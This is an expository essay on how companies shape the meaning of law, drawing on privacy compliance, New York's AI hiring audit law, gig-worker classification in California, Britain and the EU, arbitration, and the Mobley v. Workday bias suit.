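Waldman's other evidence also has limits. He found many of his interviewees at conferences or through other interviewees, so they may not represent the profession. The GDPR requires companies to keep records, so a company with extensive records may be obeying the law, protecting itself, or both. Waldman acknowledged that many privacy staff work hard for users, and in 2020 he thought it was too early to judge how far courts would defer to companies' practices.

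European authorities have since rejected some of those practices, including Meta's first legal basis for personalised advertising, so legal endogeneity is not inevitable. But Meta had relied on its own reading of the GDPR for more than four years before the Irish decision, so a company can benefit from its interpretation even if regulators eventually reject it.

### The privacy officers who went beyond the law

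Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. Many of those in the United States treated legal rules as a minimum, called themselves "stewards" of people's data, and wanted their companies to keep customers' trust even where American law required little.

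Bamberger and Mulligan argue that legal ambiguity helped privacy officers. The FTC could act against "unfair" practices without listing them in advance, so companies could not be sure that completing a checklist would protect them. A privacy officer could warn executives that the FTC, the press or customers might object to a product even if it broke no specific rule. German privacy officers also had room to develop their own solutions, but officers in the other European countries Bamberger and Mulligan studied had less.

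The studies differ partly because the researchers spoke to different people. For *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) interviewed the engineers who built products and the lawyers who wrote privacy notices. Many engineers thought privacy meant telling users what a product collected, or encrypting the data. Few remembered discussing a design individually with a lawyer or privacy officer. A chief privacy officer could therefore sincerely describe an ambitious policy that had little effect on the company's products.

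The officers' power matters too. In *Industry Unbound*, a later book based on nearly four years of fieldwork, Waldman describes companies that cut privacy budgets, isolated privacy teams from other departments and placed them under unsympathetic managers. Bamberger and Mulligan chose leaders in the field, so the officers they studied probably had unusual influence. Such an officer can use an ambiguous law to ask for more than the minimum, but an executive can also use it to overrule a weaker officer and claim that the minimum is enough.

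Pressure from regulators may help decide which happens. In his 2018 study, Waldman found that companies that had faced strong regulatory action were better at building privacy into their designs. This fits Bamberger and Mulligan's account, in which executives listened because they feared what the FTC might do. But both studies rely mainly on what employees said about their work. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to compare the data that products collect at companies with strong privacy officers and at companies with weak ones.

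### New York's law on hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year. These employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tools. Researchers can therefore study what employers published instead of what their staff said.

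The audit compares how often the software selects people of different races and sexes. Suppose it selects 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women. The rates are 40 and 30 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American employers commonly use 0.8 as a warning line, because a lower ratio can prompt an investigation under federal discrimination law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software.

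In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for audits and notices, searching as a job applicant might. The students found audits from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent). The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

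The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. A hotel that gives the score 60 percent of the weight and an interview 40 percent therefore needs an audit, while a hotel that uses the same program but reverses the weights does not. Applicants cannot see the weights. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* confirms that the law does not cover employers as long as human managers play the predominant role.

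Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which outsiders find no audit but cannot tell whether the law requires one. The employer might not use such software, might have decided that its software is exempt, or might have commissioned an audit and hidden an embarrassing result. Publishing a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost the employer far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Employers with low ratios therefore had good reason not to publish them, which may be why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

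Auditors also have discretion. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city specified what the audits should report but left auditors to decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. He called the enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. In a statement reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said that the city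 relied on complaints, but that applicants often did not know software had screened them. The city agency has since promised to look for violations more actively.

Employers' discretion seems to have been only part of the trouble, since a more determined regulator found 17 possible breaches, rather than one, under the same wording. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers responded to the law by abandoning the software altogether, even without much enforcement. That may have spared applicants a biased program, but it may also have returned them to human recruiters, whose decisions the law does not require anyone to audit for bias.

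### Companies that help write the law

Companies can also influence what a law means before it passes. In November 2021, Reuters reported, based on internal documents and interviews, that Amazon had defeated or weakened privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 American states. In Virginia, an Amazon lobbyist gave State Senator David Marsden a draft privacy bill, which he introduced and the state enacted in 2021.

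Virginia's law gives people rights over their data, including the right to see and delete it and to refuse targeted advertising. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, so people cannot sue over a violation as they can under Illinois's biometric law. Virginia's law also limits a company to collecting data that is "reasonably necessary" for the purposes it has disclosed, so a company that discloses broad purposes can justify collecting more.

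Reuters also reported on Amazon's lobbying in Washington, its home state, over a 2017 law on biometric data such as fingerprints and voiceprints. The law says the type of notice and consent required is "context-dependent", so companies make the first judgement about what they need. It also excludes data generated from photographs, video and audio recordings. Broader privacy bills in Washington, which Microsoft supported, failed in 2019, 2020 and 2021, partly because legislators disagreed over whether individuals should be able to sue. Virginia nonetheless borrowed much of their structure.

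Lobbying is only one reason such bills resemble each other. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, Waldman points out that most recent American proposals combine individual rights, such as access to one's data, with internal compliance measures, such as impact assessments. Companies and regulators had used many of these measures for years, and legislators came to see them as the normal content of a privacy law. A company practice could therefore become a legal duty even if Amazon did not draft the bill.

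### The technical standards behind the AI Act

Europe has formally given private bodies a role in defining what its AI law requires. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system such as recruitment software must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its developer must reduce the remaining risks to an "acceptable" level. The Act does not quantify either term. The European Commission has asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards that explain how to comply.

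The standards are voluntary. But once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it in the EU's official journal, authorities must presume that a system meeting the standard satisfies the parts of the Act it covers. A developer of recruitment software could follow the approved tests, assess its own compliance and sell the product. An authority that thought the software unfair could still challenge it, but would have to overcome that presumption.

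National standards bodies vote on the drafts, and experts do the detailed work in a joint committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55 percent of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part, but they have much less money to pay people to attend technical meetings for years.

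The committee needs the knowledge of companies' engineers, who understand how AI systems fail and which tests are practical. But engineers cannot determine by measurement how much unequal treatment is acceptable, and companies have an interest in the answer. The Commission can refuse to approve a weak standard, and it can write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to produce adequate ones. These powers give a public authority the final decision, if it has enough expertise to disagree with the committee.

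The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment that October, and the full set was still unfinished when the EU postponed the high-risk rules in mid-2026. The postponement shows how much influence the standards have, because legislators delayed binding duties partly to wait for standards that developers are not legally required to follow.

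### Would precise rules help?

If ambiguity lets companies define their own duties, legislators could try to remove it. A speed limit leaves a driver much less to interpret than a duty to drive safely. Some privacy rules are equally clear. Connecticut's ban on selling location data, for example, would be hard for a company's staff to turn into a checklist.

But a precise rule does not help much if it specifies only a procedure. For years, American laws have required websites to publish privacy policies, and companies have complied with long documents that hardly anyone reads. Local Law 144 is precise about how to calculate an impact ratio, but an employer can avoid calculating one by changing the weight it gives the software. Edelman's theory covers procedural rules as well as vague ones, because companies can follow a procedure without achieving its purpose.

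A precise rule about results has different problems. Suppose New York prohibited any hiring software with an impact ratio below 0.8. A small firm whose software selected four of ten men and three of ten women would fail with a ratio of 0.75, although selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A large employer whose software selected 50 percent of men and 41 percent of women would pass with 0.82. If 10,000 women applied, it would select 900 fewer of them than it would have at the men's rate. The city could add rules for small samples and large employers, but each would complicate the law and create another boundary to exploit.

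Fixed rules also become outdated, which is one reason Nemitz defends open wording. Regulators can make an open standard clearer without the legislature rewriting it. Margot Kaminski, a law professor, argues that official guidance gradually makes the GDPR's general terms definite, as intended. Waldman replies that companies act before guidance is issued and that some of it is vague too. He also notes that the FTC brought only about ten privacy cases a year, which gave lawyers few decisions to learn from.

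New York could reduce employers' discretion without fixing a ratio. It could require an audit of any software that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer gives the result, and collect the audits in a public register. Regulators could then see who had failed to file one. However, the city would have to pay for audits of its own tools, and the requirement might burden employers that use simple tools. Courts could keep an open standard and still demand better evidence. In *Leopold*, for example, the judge could have asked whether anyone had ever used the employer's complaint procedure successfully, and what happened to them afterwards.

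## Whether law reduces or reproduces inequality

Employment law moves money towards workers by making employers pay a minimum wage, grant paid leave and insure people against injury. These protections mainly cover people the law classes as employees, so a company that can classify its workers differently avoids most of the cost. Uber, DoorDash and similar companies built their businesses on workers classed as independent contractors. Governments have responded differently, so people who do almost the same job have different rights in Los Angeles, London and Milan.

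### California's AB5 and Proposition 22

When California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 5 (AB5) in 2019, it partly blamed the misclassification of employees as contractors for "the erosion of the middle class and the rise in income inequality", according to the California Supreme Court's *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024).

Under AB5, a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that it does not control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person customarily runs an independent business of the same kind. A shop that calls a plumber to fix a tap can easily prove all three, but Uber would find it much harder to show that driving passengers is outside its usual business. In October 2020, a state appeals court barred Uber and Lyft from misclassifying their drivers as contractors.

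Weeks later, 58.6 percent of voters approved Proposition 22, which overrode AB5 for app-based drivers. These drivers are contractors as long as the company does not set their hours, require them to accept particular requests or stop them from working for competitors. Companies must offer them minimum pay, accident insurance and, for some drivers, a health care subsidy. Gig companies spent $224 million on the measure, according to a CalMatters headline listed in GMSR's *California Supreme Court Watch*.

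The measure is also very hard to change. The legislature can amend it only with the votes of seven-eighths of the members of each house, and only in ways that further its purposes. Under its terms, no amendment to drivers' contractor status furthers those purposes, so in practice only another public vote could reverse it.

Several drivers and a union argued that Proposition 22 conflicted with the state constitution, which gives the legislature "unlimited" power over compensation for injured workers. The California Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in July 2024 because voters can also legislate on the subject. It left open whether Proposition 22 could stop the legislature from restoring drivers' injury cover. The Federalist Society's *California Supreme Court Upholds Prop 22*, which welcomes the ruling, warns that legislators may see this as an invitation to try. In 2025 California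 gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise and bargain collectively while remaining contractors.

### Uber's drivers in Britain

Uber's British contracts described the company as a booking agent for drivers who ran their own businesses. In practice, Uber set the fares, penalised drivers who refused too many trips and used passengers' ratings to decide who could keep driving for it. Yaseen Aslam, James Farrar and other drivers challenged the contracts' description, and in *Uber v. Aslam* (2021) the UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed with them. It reasoned that Parliament had created employment rights to protect people with little bargaining power, and that those rights would be worthless if an employer could avoid them through the wording of its contracts.

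The drivers won the status of "worker", a British category between employee and self-employed. Workers have a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays but no protection against unfair dismissal. The court also upheld a finding that the drivers were working whenever they were logged in within their licensed area and willing to accept trips. A month later Uber said it would treat its more than 70,000 British drivers as workers, but it guaranteed the minimum wage only from when a driver accepted a trip until the passenger got out.

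Small differences in how a company organises work can still change how the law classifies the people who do it. In 2023 the same court decided that Deliveroo's riders had no right to make the company negotiate with their union, largely because riders could send someone else to make a delivery.

### A week of driving

Suppose Sam is logged in to a ride-hailing app for 40 hours a week. He spends 25 hours collecting and carrying passengers and 15 hours waiting. He drives 600 miles, 400 of them on trips, and each mile costs him 40 cents, or $240 in total. His share of the fares is $540.

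These figures are hypothetical, and the table applies the same $16 minimum wage everywhere so that only Sam's legal status varies. It uses Proposition 22's original formula, which guarantees 120 percent of the minimum wage for time on trips plus 30 cents for each trip mile. Holiday pay is about 12 percent of the British minimum. The table leaves out tips and taxes.

| Sam's status | What the company must pay | What Sam keeps after car costs | Per hour logged in |
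|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor with no guarantee | $540 in fares | $300 | $7.50 |
| Contractor under Proposition 22 | $600 | $360 | $9.00 |
| British worker, paid for trips only | $640, plus $48 holiday pay | $448 | $11.20 |
| British worker, paid for all logged-in time | $880, plus $77 holiday pay | $717 | $17.92 |
| Californian employee | $640 in wages, plus $240 for the car | $640 | $16.00 |

Sam would keep $280 more as an employee than under Proposition 22, which guarantees him 20 percent more than the minimum wage, or $19.20, for each hour on a trip. As an employee, he would gain $240 in pay for waiting and $120 from full payment of his car costs, but lose the 20 percent premium, worth $80.

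Benefits widen the gap. An employee would get paid sick leave and unemployment insurance, and the employer would pay half of the main payroll taxes, while a contractor pays both halves. Under Proposition 22, Sam's 25 hours on trips would just qualify him for the full health subsidy if he bought his own insurance, but working one hour less would cut the subsidy in half.

A company that has to pay drivers for waiting time would probably try to reduce it. If it limited Sam to 30 hours a week, five of them waiting, he would earn $480 as an employee, still more than under Proposition 22. But he would lose some choice over when to work, and other drivers might lose their work altogether. New York City's minimum pay rules take waiting time into account, and in 2024 Uber and Lyft responded by locking drivers out of their apps at quiet times.

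### How much drivers earn

Researchers' estimates of drivers' real pay differ widely. Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, which also trains union leaders, estimated in 2019 that Proposition 22 would guarantee the equivalent of $5.64 an hour. They accounted for unpaid waiting time, car costs above 30 cents a mile, and taxes and benefits that an employer would otherwise cover. They were estimating the legal minimum, and many drivers would earn more from fares.

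Two studies of Seattle in 2020 measured drivers' actual earnings. James Parrott and Reich, commissioned by the city as it prepared a minimum pay law, estimated that drivers made $9.73 an hour after expenses. Researchers at Cornell University, using data from Uber and Lyft, put the typical figure at $23.25. Much of the difference came from how they treated the cost of the car. Parrott and Reich counted the full cost of using it for work, while the Cornell team reasoned that most drivers would own a car anyway and counted mainly the extra cost. The lower figure is more accurate for someone who bought a car to drive for Uber, and the higher one for someone who drives the family car for a few hours a week.

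The companies' best argument is that drivers benefit from flexibility. In a 2019 study using Uber's data, M. Keith Chen and colleagues, one of whom worked for Uber, estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much from the work as they would have under less flexible arrangements. But employment law does not require fixed shifts. A company could let employees choose their hours, although it would have less reason to if it had to pay them for waiting.

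Couriers on bicycles can fare worse than drivers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 platform workers in Paris and Bordeaux, published by the charity Médecins du Monde. They earned under €4 an hour after expenses, roughly a third of the French minimum wage. Over half said that they had gone an entire day without eating properly at least once in the previous year because they lacked money. A medical charity may reach the poorest couriers more easily than other couriers, so average pay across France could be higher.

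### The EU directive and its deadline

The European Union tried to settle the question of status with its Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), which requires authorities to judge a worker's status mainly by how the work is done, whatever the contract says. If the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise.

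The European Commission originally proposed a single presumption for the whole EU. According to Global Workplace Law and Policy's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* (2025), the final text instead obliges each country to create its own, based on its national concept of employment. The same courier could therefore still be an employee in one member state and self-employed in another. The presumption also doesn't automatically cover tax or social security, so a courier who wins the minimum wage may need a separate case to make the company pay towards a pension.

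The directive's rules on algorithms avoid part of this problem because they also protect the self-employed. Platforms must explain the main factors behind automated decisions, may not process data about a worker's emotional state, and must have a human make any decision to suspend or close an account. Some such protection already existed. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

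Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the EU directive on platform work into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and the Commission estimates that one in five is wrongly classed as self-employed.

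*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's highest court, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for implementing a directive on whistle-blowers late. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some countries plan to use the change to weaken existing labour law.

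Even a timely law might not protect everyone. In German food delivery, couriers may be employed by a subcontractor instead of the platform. A presumption of employment does little for these couriers if the subcontractor is a small firm that cannot pay or soon disappears, because they already have an employer on paper. The directive requires governments to give subcontracted workers equal protection but lets each government decide how. The upper house of Germany's parliament suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracting.

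### Why repeat litigants have the advantage

Workers and consumers also need a way to enforce their rights. In 1974 the American legal scholar Marc Galanter gave an influential explanation of why courts tend to favour the powerful even when judges are honest and rules neutral. He distinguished "one-shotters", such as a driver suing over unpaid wages, from "repeat players", such as a company that faces hundreds of similar claims.

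A company that is often in court, known as a repeat player, can write its contracts with future lawsuits in mind, employ specialists and spread the cost over many cases. It can also accept a loss in one case to avoid a bad precedent. A driver who needs rent money will usually take a good settlement offer, even if a judgment would have helped thousands of other drivers. The company can therefore settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win, so the published rulings come to favour it over time.

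Uber's history in California shows how this can happen. Drivers sued in 2013, claiming to be employees. The company settled for $20 million in 2019, before any final ruling on the drivers' status, and they remained contractors.

Galanter did not think the richer side always won. Later research on American state supreme courts from 1870 to 1970 found that stronger parties had only a modest advantage. But those courts hear few cases, and Galanter's theory predicts that many weaker parties settle or give up long before their cases get that far. Unions, public agencies and class actions can also combine many one-shotters into a repeat player, which is why companies have tried to limit class actions.

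### Arbitration, one claim at a time

Many American companies require customers and workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually. Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T for charging them $30.22 in sales tax on a phone it advertised as free. California's courts would have let them bring a class action, since hardly anyone would go to arbitration over $30. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrode California's rule.

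The court extended this approach to employment in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), again by five to four. Workers argued that a federal law protecting their right to act together also protected their right to sue together. The majority held that it did not, so employers could make workers bring claims over unpaid wages one at a time. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit for someone with a large individual claim, but it works poorly for small claims because an expert witness may cost more than the worker could win.

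Lawyers used arbitration clauses against the companies by filing many claims at once. Arbitration services charge a fee for each case, and many companies had promised to pay it, partly so that courts would consider the clause fair. In 2019 lawyers filed claims for thousands of DoorDash couriers. The company owed about $1,900 in fees for each, or roughly $9.5 million for 5,010 couriers, and refused to pay. In 2020 Judge William Alsup ordered DoorDash to arbitrate and remarked on the hypocrisy of forcing workers into arbitration and then trying to avoid it.

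Other companies also gave in. Uber disclosed in 2019 that settling claims from about 60,000 drivers would cost at least $146 million. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause for customers in 2021, after about 75,000 people filed claims over its Alexa devices. Some companies instead rewrote their terms so that arbitrators would hear claims in small batches, which could leave people waiting for years. In 2024 a federal appeals court refused to enforce one such system used by Live Nation and Ticketmaster.

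A company can also lose its right to arbitration through careless design. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) notes that a federal judge refused to send customers of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to arbitration because its sign-up page did not display the terms clearly enough. The company can fix this by redesigning the page.

### The need to show concrete harm

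Even when people avoid arbitration, a federal court may not hear their claims. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a TransUnion credit report flagged him as a possible match with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. A jury awarded more than $60 million to Ramirez and 8,184 others whose files contained similar alerts.

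In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of the 8,185 people with false alerts in their TransUnion files had no right to sue over them in federal court. TransUnion had sent businesses misleading reports about 1,853 of these people during the period at issue. No business had seen the alerts on the other 6,332, and the majority did not consider a false alert on file a concrete harm in itself. Congress had given consumers a right to accurate files, but under this ruling it cannot let people sue in federal court just by making a practice illegal.

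The majority wanted to stop private plaintiffs from enforcing the law on the public's behalf, which it considered the job of elected officials. But harm from data often resembles the false alerts, because a company may hold damaging information for years before anyone uses it. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule. In Illinois, for example, people can sue over a face scan without showing that they lost anything, so a person's protection depends partly on their state.

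### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many large employers use to manage applications. Every employer rejected him, one of them at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

His case could succeed without proof that anyone intended this. Under the theory of disparate impact, American law prohibits some practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group without a sufficient business reason. The theory is especially important for algorithms because they can learn from past hiring a pattern that no manager chose.

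Workday first argued that it could not be liable because it was not Mobley's prospective employer. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains. Without that theory, an employer could use a software company that discrimination law did not cover to reject candidates.

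In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. In January 2026 Workday argued that federal age law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had reached that conclusion in other cases. The AARP Foundation, which represents older Americans, sought permission to argue the opposite, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026).

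The case grew in June 2026, when Lin let the plaintiffs use California law for people who had applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software used gaps in a person's work history as a sign of disability. Workday maintains that its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

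By 10 November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. That day, Workday asked Lin to break up the group and not to allow class actions on the other claims. It argued that there was no evidence that its AI had scored the overwhelming majority of those people. It also pointed out that people reported the same rejections and silence both from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

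Workday's comparison is relevant, but such reports cannot show whether the software changed anyone's chances. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained from Workday did not include it. Applicants therefore have to prove an effect that neither they nor their expert can measure directly. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she grants them, most of the 15,000 would have to sue alone or give up.

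### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Unlike Mobley, a government agency can demand records from many employers and pursue the same issue for years. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, supported Mobley in 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the agency relied on its own guidance about algorithms, which it later deleted.

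On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The EEOC then told its staff to close most pending complaints based solely on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against unintentional discrimination by organisations that receive federal money.

The administration argues that fear of claims over unequal results pushes employers to hire by race, which is discrimination. That is a real risk if an employer assumes any unequal result is illegal. But the law lets an employer keep a test that is necessary for the job, and it applies to software that excludes people for reasons unrelated to their work.

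Trump's order could not repeal the disparate impact provision that Congress added to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Private plaintiffs can still rely on it, and state agencies can still apply disparate impact when enforcing their own laws. California's rules on automated hiring tools took effect in October 2025. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicts fewer federal cases and more state and private ones. Few applicants have sued so far, partly because many do not know that software screened them, and they can no longer turn to the federal agency best placed to find out.

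### Viljoen's doubts about legal authority

Viljoen's second criticism of legalist reform is that it assumes law expresses what the public wants. If the law does not, a company that obeys it gains undeserved authority from it. Viljoen points to climate change, mass incarceration and growing economic inequality as injustices that law has failed to correct.

Her main evidence concerns the US Supreme Court, which she criticizes for strengthening corporations' constitutional rights, weakening protections against discrimination and making it harder for workers and consumers to sue. Her examples include *Concepcion* and *Epic Systems*. Lee Epstein and Mitu Gulati found in 2022 that businesses had won about 63 percent of their cases under Chief Justice John Roberts, roughly 15 percentage points more than under any other chief justice in the previous century. This finding fits her account, but the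 court chooses which cases to hear, so the win rate does not prove bias in any single decision.

She also warns against relying on courts even when they help. The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), but Southern schools did not integrate on a large scale until Congress acted ten years later. Later judges read such rulings more narrowly. More than half of American schoolchildren are now in districts where over 75 percent of pupils are white or over 75 percent are nonwhite.

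*Brown* can also support the opposite view, since a court that always follows the majority is of little use to a minority. Elected Southern legislatures had imposed segregation while keeping many Black citizens from voting, and only the court was willing to challenge them.

### E. P. Thompson's defence of law

England's Black Act of 1723 openly served the rich. It punished dozens of offences with death, including hunting deer in disguise, and helped large landowners take over forests that poorer people used. The Marxist historian E. P. Thompson studied the Act in *Whigs and Hunters* (1975), yet in the same book he called the rule of law "an unqualified human good".

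Thompson thought law could make the rulers' power seem legitimate only if it sometimes bound the rulers too. If poor people lost every case, nobody would believe the law was fair, so the powerful had to follow rules that sometimes let ordinary people win. DoorDash's defeat over arbitration fees fits this pattern, because the company was held to a system it had chosen and a contract it had written. So does *Aslam*, in which Uber lost before four successive tribunals and courts.

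The historian Morton Horwitz replied in 1977 that the rule of law also restrains governments that want to use their power to help the poor, and that formal equality helps shrewd and wealthy people manipulate the rules. Later events give both men some support. Uber had to pay its British drivers more, but it did not pay them for the waiting time that the court had counted as work.

Viljoen cites Thompson with approval and wants reformers to keep using law, but mainly to rely less on courts and more on legislation won through politics. Proposition 22 is a problem for that strategy. An elected legislature passed AB5 to reduce inequality, a court enforced it, and the voters overturned it. Viljoen could answer that $224 million in spending made the vote unfair, and that the Supreme Court allowed such spending in 1978 when it struck down a Massachusetts ban on corporate spending in referendums.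 Even so, a public vote can protect a company's business model as effectively as any court ruling, and can be harder to reverse.

### What is particular to the United States

Viljoen draws most of her examples from the United States, and some of her argument depends on American institutions. The US Supreme Court can strike down acts of Congress, and its judges serve for life. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so a government that dislikes their reading of employment law can change the law with an ordinary majority. *Aslam* depended on judges giving full effect to rights that Parliament had created.

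Forced arbitration is also less of a barrier elsewhere. British law generally prevents employers from using a contract to keep workers out of employment tribunals. Uber's Canadian contract required drivers to take disputes to the Netherlands and pay about $14,500 in advance. David Heller, a courier who earned a few hundred dollars a week, challenged the clause, and Canada's Supreme Court refused to enforce it in 2020.

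Other barriers exist on both sides of the Atlantic. Richard Lloyd, a British consumer campaigner, sued Google for secretly tracking more than four million iPhone users. In 2021, nine months after siding with Uber's drivers, the UK Supreme Court refused to let him claim damages for all the users without proving what each had suffered.
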